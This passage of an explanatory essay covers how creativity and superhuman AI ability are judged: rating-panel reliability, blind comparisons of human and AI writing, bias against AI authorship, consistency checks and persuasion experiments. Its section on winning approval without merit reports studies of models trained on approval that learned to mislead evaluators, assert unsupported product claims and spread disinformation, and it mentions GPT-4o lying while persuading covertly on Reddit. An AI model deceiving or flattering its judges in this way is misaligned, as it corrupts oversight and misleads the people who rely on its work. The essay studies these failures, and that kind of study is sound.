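- If the task is new, the judges also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that researchers can check that "creative" doesn't just mean "well made".

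The researchers then calculate how reliable the ratings are, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the figure is at least 0.70, they usually accept each work's average rating as its score.

When judges score works relative to one another, a score has no meaning outside that set of works. A collage that averages 5 out of 6 among schoolchildren's collages might average 1 if the set also included some by Henri Matisse. So a high score for an AI system can't show that it is superhuman unless the judges also rated work by the best humans.

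### How a panel can be reliable when its members disagree

Reliability here means the correlation we should expect between one panel's average scores and those of a second panel of the same size, made up of the same kind of people. Suppose that every judge's ratings have a variance of 1 and that any two judges correlate at *r*. If we add up the ratings of *n* judges, the total has a variance of *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*. The totals from two separate panels have a covariance of *n*<sup>2</sup>*r*. Dividing the second by the first gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

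reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Two judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.3 disagree a lot, but the average rating of ten such judges has a reliability of 3/3.7, or about 0.81. Six are enough to pass Amabile's test, with 0.72. Averaging partly cancels out the judges' individual quirks and keeps whatever they have in common.

Judges may agree for reasons other than creativity. If two judges correlate at 0.3 only because both like long poems, a panel of ten will still have a reliability of 0.81, and its scores will mostly measure length. A large enough panel can be reliable even when individual judges barely agree. A hundred judges who correlate at 0.1 have a reliability of 0.92. High reliability therefore means that another panel of the same kind would give similar scores, but not that those scores are right.

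Hennessey and colleagues define a product as highly creative if appropriate judges independently agree that it is, so the judges' shared verdict cannot be wrong. This definition works well for an experiment on whether offering children a prize makes their collages less creative, but less well for the claim that a machine writes better than any human, because people who hear that claim want to know whether other critics and later readers would agree. *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity* defends the collective judgment of experts as the most valid measure available, but concedes that experts in other times and places may reach different conclusions.

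Reliability also depends on which works the judges see. Suppose that differences in quality account for 30% of the variance in each judge's ratings, and personal reactions for the other 70%. Any two judges' ratings then correlate at 0.3. If the quality of a new set of works has half the standard deviation, the variance due to quality falls to a quarter, from 30 units to 7.5, while the variance due to personal reactions stays at 70. The correlation falls to 7.5/77.5, or about 0.10, and the reliability of a ten-person panel drops from 0.81 to 0.52. A panel that easily separates good students from bad ones may therefore be unable to separate a leading novelist from a machine of similar ability. Hume also expected his qualified judges to differ in such cases.

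### Experts and novices

Experts are expensive and busy, so researchers have often wondered whether students could replace them. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) tested this with 205 science-fiction haiku, each written by a college student in ten minutes. Ten published poets and 106 other students rated the poems' creativity from 1 to 6.

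The poets agreed with one another more than the students did. The students' panel had a higher reliability, 0.94 against the poets' 0.83, only because it had more people. When Kaufman and colleagues used the Spearman–Brown formula to adjust both panels to ten people, the reliability was 0.80 for the poets and 0.58 for the students. The same formula gives a correlation of about 0.3 between two poets' ratings and about 0.12 between two students' ratings.

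The students and the poets also liked different poems. The two panels' average scores correlated at only 0.22. Random error can't explain much of this, because both panels were large enough to be reliable. The usual correction for error, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, raises the figure only to about 0.24. A second student panel would probably have given almost the same scores as the first, and so would also have disagreed with the poets.

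In other fields the gap is smaller. Cseh and Jeffries describe research in which novices' ratings of films correlated very highly with professional critics' ratings, although the critics gave lower marks. Another study found that three fashion experts agreed with one another no more than three novices did. People with some training could stand in for experts when judging creative writing but not engineering designs. Perhaps most people have watched enough films to develop standards for them, but few have read much haiku.

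Experts of different kinds also disagree. In Amabile's early research, artists' ratings of children's collages correlated at 0.65 with art teachers' ratings and at 0.44 with psychologists' ratings. The claim that experts prefer a work is therefore incomplete unless we know what kind of experts they are.

Hennessey and colleagues recommend judges whose expertise matches or exceeds that of the people who made the work. No human could meet that condition when judging work by a system that was already better than every human.

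### Whether disagreement is information

Amabile's technique treats disagreement between judges as a problem that averaging solves. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue that such disagreement is often useful information about taste. They recruited 28 evaluators in 13 countries from Contra, a network of freelance creative professionals. The evaluators judged AI designs for landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos at three stages of work, from first ideas to final corrections.

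Four AI models responded to each of 93 prompts. The evaluators compared the results in pairs and then rated each one from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal. They made 5,940 pairwise choices, gave 5,940 ratings and wrote 3,675 comments.

The evaluators consistently agreed more about prompt adherence than about visual appeal. They also agreed about obvious faults, such as illegible text, but relied more on personal taste once every design was acceptable. One thought an advertising image was "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

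Hopkins and colleagues used Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when everyone ranks the items in the same order, to measure how agreement on rankings changed as the work progressed. For advertising images, *W* rose from 0.345 at the first stage to 0.549 at the last. With five evaluators, that corresponds to an average correlation between two people's rankings of about 0.18 at first and 0.44 at the end. The reliability of the five-person panel would rise from about 0.53 to 0.79, so the panel would fail Amabile's test on first ideas and pass it on finished advertisements. For landing pages, *W* fell from 0.484 to 0.333, because by the end all four models produced pages that worked.

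An average hides this kind of disagreement. A poster rated 5 and 1 has the same average as a poster rated 3 twice, but a client who wants to attract attention might choose the first. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that developers should make models dependable where professionals agree and easy to steer where they don't.

Low agreement doesn't show that evaluators have different tastes, since careless evaluators would also disagree. One way to tell is to check whether each person's judgments are consistent over time. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi et al., 2026) reports a similar test, using about 3,000 expert scores for some 300 AI-generated product ideas. The experts' exact scores often agreed no better than chance. Yet a language model usually predicted an expert's scores better when it had seen examples of that expert's other scores than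 when it had seen examples from other experts. If the scores had been random, the expert's own examples would not have helped more.

Some of this consistency may come from strictness, because an expert who always gives low marks is easy to predict even if their taste is ordinary. The experts also did not always agree more about facts than about taste. In materials chemistry, they agreed moderately about how innovative an idea was (0.46, where 0 is chance) but agreed less than chance would produce about whether it was technically sound (−0.28). Only four experts worked on that field, so these figures are uncertain.

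The Human Creativity Benchmark ranks only AI models, so, like the chatbot arenas, it can't show how they compare with human designers.

### Blind comparisons of human and AI writing

In early tests that Tuhin Chakrabarty and other researchers published in 2024, creative-writing experts judged stories by the language models of the time to be far worse than stories by professionals.

A year later, the result depended on how the researchers used the model. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked human writers and AI systems for passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The human writers had all trained for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the main American qualification in creative writing. 28 MFA-trained writers and 516 university-educated members of the public then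 compared human and AI passages in pairs, without knowing which was which, and made 10,920 judgments in total. The writers never judged their own work.

At first the AI systems (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) worked from instructions and examples, as a chatbot does for an ordinary user. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT for each of 30 authors by training it further on that author's complete works. The table gives the odds ratio for each comparison, followed by the percentage of pairs in which readers chose the AI passage.

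| Readers | AI text | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Prompted | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) |
| General public | Prompted | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| MFA-trained | Fine-tuned | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General public | Fine-tuned | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. This squares the ordinary odds, which makes the difference look larger than it does in the percentages. If readers choose the AI passage 58% of the time, the ratio is (0.58/0.42)<sup>2</sup>, or about 1.9, but the lead on the Elo scale is only about 55 points.

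MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human writers to the prompted AI, but slightly preferred the fine-tuned AI to the human writers. A team that tested only prompted systems would have concluded that AI was far behind. The results therefore depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a system's best performance. This dependence and the age of the three models, which all date from 2024, are reasons to treat the results as a minimum for current systems.

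Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing clichés and other habits typical of AI prose. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. MFA-trained readers were less likely to choose prompted passages that Pangram scored as more AI-like. This tendency was much weaker among the general public.

The study is good evidence that an AI system can beat typical MFA-trained writers at short imitations, as judged by other MFA-trained writers. That would be superhuman only in a weak sense, because the AI was not compared with the best writers in the world. The AI may not even have beaten the best writer in the study. If it won 65% of its comparisons with 21 of the 28 writers and 37% with the other seven, its overall average would still be 58%. To rule this out, researchers would have to identify the strongest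 writers and compare the AI with each of them on new passages.

The task also favoured imitation. A human who writes 450 words in the style of Han Kang does not have to come up with that style, as Han Kang did. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that the passages also required original choices about words, voice and framing. They expect models to manage longer narratives soon, but their test did not measure whether a passage could be part of a good novel.

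*Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4o with a more distinguished writer, Alberto Moravia, a leading Italian novelist of the twentieth century. Twenty readers rated two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by Moravia without knowing who had written them, and gave the AI stories slightly higher ratings on average. This is closer to a comparison with the best humans, but 20 readers' opinions of one Moravia story can't show how ChatGPT compares with him as a writer.

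Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran a much larger test with the general public. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three written by humans and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to the news report *Study: AI-generated stories rated better quality than human-written ones*. Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% more engaging, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026).

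With so many readers, we can be fairly confident about which of these six stories people liked, but much less confident about AI and human stories in general, because there were only three of each. Even if AI and human stories were equally good overall, all three AI stories would outrank all three human ones by luck in one out of 20 such experiments. Adding more stories would make that less likely, but recruiting another 10,000 readers would not.

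The news agency dpa reported the study under the headline *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). Writing stories that pass as human is a different achievement from writing well. A forger whose paintings pass as Vermeers has not surpassed Vermeer, and if a system wrote better stories than any human, readers might easily recognise them as AI-generated for that reason.

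### What happens when readers know the author

Sears and Weisberg also told each reader whether a person or an AI had written the story, and some of these labels were false. The AI stories got even higher ratings when readers thought a person had written them.

Many other experiments have found the same bias. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, a 2026 paper, reports that readers rate creative writing lower when they believe an AI wrote it or helped to write it. According to *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of this research, the belief lowered ratings by an average of 6.2% across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, and the effect was statistically significant in 14 of the experiments. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes how the researchers tried poetry and prose, different emotional tones, and stories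 about humans, aliens, animals and robots. None of these changes consistently reduced the penalty. The paper found that readers give lower ratings because they consider the same words less authentic when they believe a machine wrote them.

This penalty is about as large as the AI stories' lead for quality in the Villanova study. The two percentages may not be strictly comparable, but disclosing that a work is by AI could plausibly cancel most of such a lead. A panel that knows which works are by AI can therefore reach the opposite verdict from one that doesn't.

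The bias affects people's ratings more than their behavior. In an experiment with 654 participants, *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) found that labeling a story as AI-written lowered readers' ratings of it but not the time they spent reading it or the amount they would pay to finish it. Using language models as judges doesn't solve the problem because they also prefer human writers, as the title of *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) indicates.

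Other information about an author also affects ratings. Hennessey asked students to rate collages by children and adults. Students who were told the artists' ages gave higher ratings than those who were not, even when the ages were false. They gave the highest ratings to adults' collages that were labeled as children's work.

Researchers who want to compare texts should hide the author's identity, although a blind test does not measure any value readers place on a work having a human author.

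### Literary prizes as an uncontrolled test

Prize juries resemble Amabile's panels. *Trouble with creativity* defends her technique by pointing out that experts also decide the Pulitzer and Booker Prizes. But this resemblance doesn't necessarily mean that a prize for an AI-written book would prove that AI can match the best authors.

Prizes are much less controlled than experiments. Jurors usually discuss the entries, so their opinions aren't independent, and they may know who wrote each book. Many prizes also restrict AI, so an absence of AI winners doesn't show that AI writes badly. In November 2025, for example, the organisers of New Zealand's main book awards ruled two books out of the 2026 fiction prize because the designers had used AI for the covers, though nobody had suggested that AI wrote either text.

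Rie Kudan, the best-known prizewinner to disclose using AI text, won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most important literary awards, in January 2024. She said that about 5% of her winning novel came word for word from ChatGPT. The novel features an AI chatbot, so some of this text was meant to sound like a machine. The jury judged Kudan's whole book, so its decision shows that a very good novelist can make use of AI text, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT can write a prize-winning novel.

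Even an entirely AI-written winner would be hard to interpret without knowing how many AI entries lost. If AI stories were exactly as good as the others in a short story competition with 2,000 entries, one of them would win 20% of the time if AI wrote 400 entries and 80% of the time if it wrote 1,600. Organisers can't count the AI entries by asking entrants, who have a reason to lie if the rules forbid AI. They can't rely on detection software either, because Pangram missed 97% of the fine-tuned passages in Chakrabarty's study. Results from 2025 and 2026 all have this problem, and suspicions about particular winners don't help, since a suspicious style doesn't confirm that someone used AI.

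### Human selection and editing

A person who publishes an AI story has usually chosen it from several drafts, so it can be much better than the system's typical draft. If the quality of a system's drafts follows a normal distribution, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, better than roughly 94% of everything the system writes. The best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above.

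Finding the best draft takes judgment, which a person may have and the system may lack. Suppose someone no more skilled than the judges in the earlier example, whose ratings correlate with one another at 0.3, picks one draft out of ten. That person's ratings correlate at √0.3, or about 0.55, with the shared view of such judges. The gain falls from about 1.5 standard deviations to 0.84, so the chosen draft would be better than about 80% of drafts. An excellent editor would gain more from the same ten drafts, and the extra gain would be due to the editor.

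Human editing also raises the question of how much credit the model deserves. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a model and generating enough text for a novel costs a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the writers in their study would charge. But they leave out the human labor of turning that text into a coherent novel, which might be most of the work.

Mixed authorship is also normal in professional practice. Hopkins and colleagues surveyed 50 creative professionals in November 2025. AI supported between 1% and 25% of the creative process for 27 of them, by their own estimate, and between 25% and 50% for another 16. Only one did not use it at all. So an impressive advertisement "made with AI" is often evidence of what a skilled designer can do with a good tool.

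Selecting among drafts is legitimate, since novelists also discard drafts and have editors. But as with other tools, a comparison has to state what help each side had. If the system picks and revises its own drafts, the result counts as the system's own work, however many drafts it needed.

### One good piece or a varied body of work

Almost all these experiments judge one passage or story at a time, so a system could win every comparison by writing the same excellent story again and again. Readers would notice the repetition only if they read several of its stories.

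There is good evidence that language models repeat themselves and one another. For the 2025 paper *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest to a weaver. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who relied on AI for creative writing produced less varied work as a group. Hopkins and colleagues think professionals' main frustration with AI tools is often that the work is too similar, rather than bad.

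The fine-tuned passages in Chakrabarty's study did not have this fault, but their variety came from 30 human authors, and a separate version of the model was trained for each one. The study doesn't show that the model could have invented 30 styles as distinct as theirs. This matters when deciding whether to call a model "superhuman", because people admire the greatest writers partly for doing something nobody had done before.

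Choosing among drafts also helps less when they are similar. If a system's drafts vary half as much in quality, picking the best of ten improves the result by half as much. Developers may be able to increase variety, for example by training on more kinds of writing or by asking the system to avoid its earlier ideas. However, more variety is not always better, since random words would be extremely varied.

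A panel could test this by judging collections instead of single pieces. Each judge might read 20 stories by one system and 20 by one leading author, then say which collection is better. Whether to compare the system with one author or with a group depends on the claim. Many good novelists return to the same themes throughout their careers, so a system might be more varied than any one of them but much less varied than all of them together. The comparison with one author is enough to show that a system is a superhuman writer. If a few systems wrote most of the fiction people read, the more important comparison would be with the combined work of human authors.

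## Judging work that exceeds the judges' own ability

Manheim argues that when a machine is better than every available judge, people in many fields will probably fail to notice that it has become superhuman.

The argument starts from how systems are usually tested. For a system that reads medical scans, researchers ask experts to label a set of scans, then count how often the system agrees. While the system is much worse than the experts, nearly every disagreement is the system's mistake, so a higher score means a better system. Near the experts' level, many disagreements are the experts' mistakes, and the score no longer separates good systems from better ones. Beyond that level, the test counts correct answers as mistakes, such as when the system detects a cancer that no doctor can yet see in a scan the experts labelled healthy.

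Grandmasters who grade chess moves make the same kind of error, but game results reveal it. People judging a program that reads scans have no game results to check their grades against.

Suppose the experts' labels are right for 90% of the scans. A perfect system then agrees with the labels 90% of the time, while a system that copies the experts, mistakes included, scores 100%. A second doctor who is also right 90% of the time, but whose mistakes are independent of the experts', would agree with the labels in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, which is still below the perfect system's score. But if the second doctor makes exactly the same mistakes as the experts, the doctor scores 100% and the perfect system looks worse. Manheim's argument is therefore strongest where experts tend to make the same mistakes, as critics or economists with the same training may well do.

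A test can also be too easy. Burden notes that two test-takers who both score 99% may differ in ability if the test can't distinguish between high performers.

### Where checking is easier than finding

Judges can assess a machine that exceeds their own ability if they can check an answer they could not have found. The Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, concerned maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of complex numbers into another. It held that if such a map has an inverse near every point, it has an inverse overall. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on social media. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he found it using the company's model Fable 5.

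People could check Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture without being better mathematicians than Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao explains it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The counterexample consists of three formulas, which turn (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all into (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this with school arithmetic, and a map that sends three points to the same place has no inverse. Showing that the map does have an inverse near every point takes only a short calculation. Finding the formulas was much harder, because more than a thousand terms in that calculation have to cancel out. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement, also confirms the result with a proof checker.

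Some tasks have no final answer but are still easy to score at any level of performance. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* gives the example of making numerical programs run faster. Timing a program works just as well when it is far faster than anything a human has written.

Some work in politics, persuasion and art is easier to check than to produce. A loophole in a tax bill may be very hard to find, but a competent lawyer can confirm it once someone points it out. If a machine proposes a coalition agreement to five hostile parties, each can say whether it prefers the agreement to a new election. In persuasion, anyone can check whether a listener signed a petition. In art, a reader can check that a detective story's clues fit only one suspect, and a musician can check that a canon still works when played backwards.

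These checks usually cover only part of what people care about. The lawyer can't confirm as easily that closing the loophole will help the country, and a canon can obey every rule and still be dull. Confirming one fault is also easier than confirming that there are none, since a critic who finds no hole in a plot may have missed one.

### Recognising work that one could not produce

One objection to Manheim is that audiences often recognise excellence they could not produce. Most people who laugh at a joke could not have written it. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes how this might work when people have tacit knowledge, meaning they can judge each example correctly but can't state the rule they are using. A computer trained on enough of their judgments can learn the rule and search for the example that scores highest. It would then find a better example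 than they can, and they could still recognise it as good.

This is a good reply for work meant to affect an existing audience, such as jokes, pop songs and thrillers. If listeners enjoy a machine's songs more than any human's, they don't need a superior critic to tell them so. They may be less able to say how much better the songs are, or to choose between two machines whose songs they enjoy that much.

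The objection is weaker when the audience has to learn something before it can appreciate the work. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical system that keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse can't understand the designs, an engineering student can learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace may find nothing new in them. The Go program AlphaGo played moves that professionals would rarely have chosen, and human players improved by studying them. But those players knew the moves were worth studying because AlphaGo won. A reader baffled by a strange novel has no such evidence and may stop reading. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly in Herman Melville's lifetime, and critics took about 70 years to recognise it as a masterpiece.

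Being able to recognize good work also helps little when its merit depends on its consequences. Voters may love a pension reform that will bankrupt the fund in 30 years.

### Consistency checks

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes looking for sets of answers that can't all be right. Even if nobody knows a football team's chance of winning the World Cup, it can't be higher than the team's chance of getting through the group stage. A forecaster who breaks this rule has made a mistake, and a judge doesn't need to be good at forecasting to see it.

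The method finds errors even in superhuman systems. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value of a chess position without pawns or castling. Yet when Fluri and colleagues did this to 200,000 such positions, the engine Leela Chess Zero changed its evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), in 0.6% of cases. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

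GPT-4, now long obsolete, did much worse at forecasting. The probabilities it gave for an event happening and not happening should have added up to 100%, but in 10.9% of cases the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. When the researchers told it to consider both questions together, that share fell to 2.9%. But large differences between its answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3% of cases. Fixing one kind of inconsistency may leave others in place.

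Leela is superhuman despite failing some checks, so a failure doesn't show that a system is worse than humans. Passing doesn't show that it is better either, because someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes both of the tests just described without knowing anything about the future. In politics, checks could expose an adviser that praises a tax when one party proposes it and condemns the same tax when another party does. They are less useful in art, because contradicting the poet's previous poem doesn't make a new one worse.

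### Waiting for the outcome

If a system reports a cancer that doctors can't yet see, they may be able to see it a year later. Researchers can then go back to the old scans and correct the system's score, though Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone will do so.

Waiting for results doesn't work if the judges' opinion determines what happens. If doctors reject an unusual treatment that a machine recommends, they never find out whether it would have worked. Fluri and colleagues mention a similar problem in criminal justice, where jailing a suspect makes it impossible to check a prediction that the suspect would reoffend. Governments are also least likely to try advice that their experts find absurd, which is where a machine's judgment would differ most from human judgment.

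A government could test the machine's advice by following it in a randomly chosen half of its towns. That is practical for bus timetables or tax reminders, but not for a new constitution, which has to apply to the whole country. Some outcomes also take so long to appear that the machine will be obsolete before anyone knows how good its advice was.

Even a good outcome measure may not show how far a system surpasses humans. Manheim considers self-driving cars superhumanly safe because they have fewer accidents than human drivers. But the cars have to obey speed limits, so their record doesn't show whether they would still be safer than humans at much higher speeds.

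### Judges helped by AI, and chains of judges

Another remedy is to give human judges an AI assistant. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to an OpenAI model from 2023. But the model's answers were right 75% of the time, so the participants would have done better by accepting them.

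Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. In a second experiment, people grew more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which found that when the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

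Assistance can work much better when it makes answers easy to check. American courts review millions of default judgments a year, typically in cases where the defendant never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that assesses whether a case meets the legal requirements and cites the relevant documents. On requirements that involve long searches through documents, it reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%. The citations probably help because a reviewer can open the document and see whether, say, a signature is there. Whether an economic plan is wise can't be checked this way, because no document contains the answer.

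Some researchers propose a chain of judges, so that each judge has to assess only a slightly better system. In one version, people train a model to predict their preferences, that model helps to train and judge a more capable one, and so on. But errors can accumulate. If each judge has a 95% chance of assessing the next correctly, and one mistake spoils everything after it, a chain of ten assessments has about a 60% chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) of being correct throughout.

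In matters of taste, a chain could also drift without anyone making an obvious mistake. Each judge might approve a successor with slightly different preferences, until the last one admires novels that the first would have rejected. The people at the start would not know whether the last judge had better taste than they did or could no longer tell what makes a novel good.

### Winning approval without merit

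Persuasive skill also makes judging harder because a persuasive system can influence its judges. This doesn't matter if the task is only to change minds, since a changed mind is a success. But if people are judging the system's policy advice, its persuasiveness can make the advice seem better than it is.

Suppose half of a system's plans are good, and judges approve 80% of the good plans and 45% of the bad ones. The approval rate is 62.5%. If the system learns to defend its bad plans so well that judges approve 70% of them, approval rises to 75% although the plans are no better. Someone who saw only the approval rate could not tell this system from an honest one that had raised its share of good plans from 50% to 86%.

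Developers could cause this by accident, because they often train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second rates highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used a version of this method to train a small model to answer questions about long stories. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The share of answers they approved rose by 9.4 percentage points after training, but the model was hardly any more accurate. They approved 46.7% of its wrong answers before training and 70.2% after.

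*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), a reanalysis by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. They report that the software had cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information it needed for 86–88% of the questions. The second model, which rated the answers, never saw the stories. When the researchers supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They retested only one of the original set-ups and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators.

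In *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, the LessWrong version of the post, the original researchers reply that they deliberately withheld the stories from the rating model because people with little time can't check long documents either. The experiment is poor evidence about training in which judges can check the answers, but judges assessing work beyond their ability may be in much the same position as a rating model that isn't given the story.

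*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a small model that advised shoppers and was trained for user satisfaction. When the model had no information about whether a product had the feature a shopper wanted, it said the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, it made the same claim in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. The researchers also estimated what the model internally treated as true, and concluded that training had mainly made it less likely to report the facts, rather than more confused about them.

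In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. One model's campaign statements beat those of its untrained version in 54.9% of contests, while the share containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. The share of the other model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. But the first model's social media posts became more popular while the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so a system can win approval without becoming less truthful. The simulated audiences were language models, but real people also preferred one trained model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

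*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) checked 466,769 claims that AI systems made in political conversations with people whose views they were trying to change. The training and prompting methods that made the systems more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Selecting systems by approval can have the same effect as training them on approval. A ministry that tries 50 AI advisers and keeps the one its officials like best may have chosen the one that gives the best advice or the one that is best at flattering them. The ministry could test for this by asking each system to argue for some plans with known flaws and counting how often officials approve them. The test would catch only advisers that make the kinds of mistake the ministry can already recognise.

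## Persuasion measured by changes in attitude and behaviour

To measure how well a system changes people's minds, testers can divide volunteers into groups at random, let the system talk to one group, and compare what the groups then believe or do. They don't need anyone to judge the quality of the system's work.

### A difference between randomised groups

Testers calculate a persuasive effect by subtracting the control group's average outcome from the average among people who met the persuader. Suppose support for a policy starts at an average of 40 out of 100 in both groups. After the conversations, it averages 53 among those who met the persuader and 42 in the control group, whose members chatted about something unrelated. The effect is 11 points rather than 13, because support would have risen by 2 points anyway.

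Nobody can measure a conversation's effect on one person, because nobody can know what that person would have thought without it. Comparing people who had the conversation with people who didn't can still give a quite precise estimate of the average effect. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 1,000 members, the standard error of the difference between the groups' averages is 20 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.9 points.

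Measuring changes in attitude and behaviour gives a scale on which zero means that the persuader made no difference, and a persuader's score doesn't depend on which rivals took part. An AI with an effect of 12 points can therefore be called twice as persuasive as a human with an effect of 6. Elo ratings and expert panels provide no comparable scale. Measuring change also still works when a persuader is more skilled than any available judge, because listeners don't have to understand what moved them.

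*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) compared people's positions before and after reading a text, rather than asking them how convincing it seemed. The 835 participants read texts on ten divisive American issues, and GPT-4's personalised arguments changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did.

The two measures can also rank the same model differently. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research group Forethought, describes two tests of GPT-4o based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. OpenAI's contractors rated its arguments at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly had it argue on the forum itself, it ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The tests differed in more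 than the measure, because the model also lied on the forum, posing as a rape victim from one of its accounts.

A "point" means different things for petitions and attitude scales. For petitions, one point means that one more person in every hundred signs. On an attitude scale from 0 to 100, it is a one-point change in the average score, so an 11-point effect could mean that everyone moved 11 points or that about one person in nine moved from one end to the other.

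Effects also depend on the audience and the issue, so it is risky to use a human score from another experiment. According to Smithsonian magazine, professional video advertisements typically shift opinions on policy issues by about 4.5 points. But when Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, showed people a short video about college fees for immigrants in the United States illegally, support for the policy rose by 13.5 points. They also studied the minimum wage, but for that issue they had to use an advertisement's effect from an earlier experiment. That effect was 9.7 points, but it fell to 5.9 when they reweighted the earlier participants to resemble their own.

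AI chatbots did better than the videos on both issues, with average effects of 20.3 and 13.6 points. This is a fair comparison of two campaign methods, but not of two persuaders doing the same task, because the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words and could answer objections.

### The record before 2026

Early experiments that did compare AI with humans gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers seven studies published up to May 2025 that met its criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate results. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), so there was no sign of an overall difference.

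The results varied much more than chance would explain. When Hölbling and colleagues tested the type of AI model, the format and the topic separately, none clearly accounted for the variation, but a statistical model that included all three explained 82% of it. In that model, AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics.

This is weak evidence, because the researchers fitted a model with six parameters to 12 results and warn that the good fit may be an accident. By the model's estimates, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were also more persuasive than the GPT-4 family, which is hard to believe. Two of the 12 results were only ratings of how effective a message seemed. The finding about conversations agrees with later work, but the meta-analysis mainly shows that AI systems up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet were not consistently more persuasive than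 the people they were compared with, few of whom were experts.

### Four experiments against prepared humans

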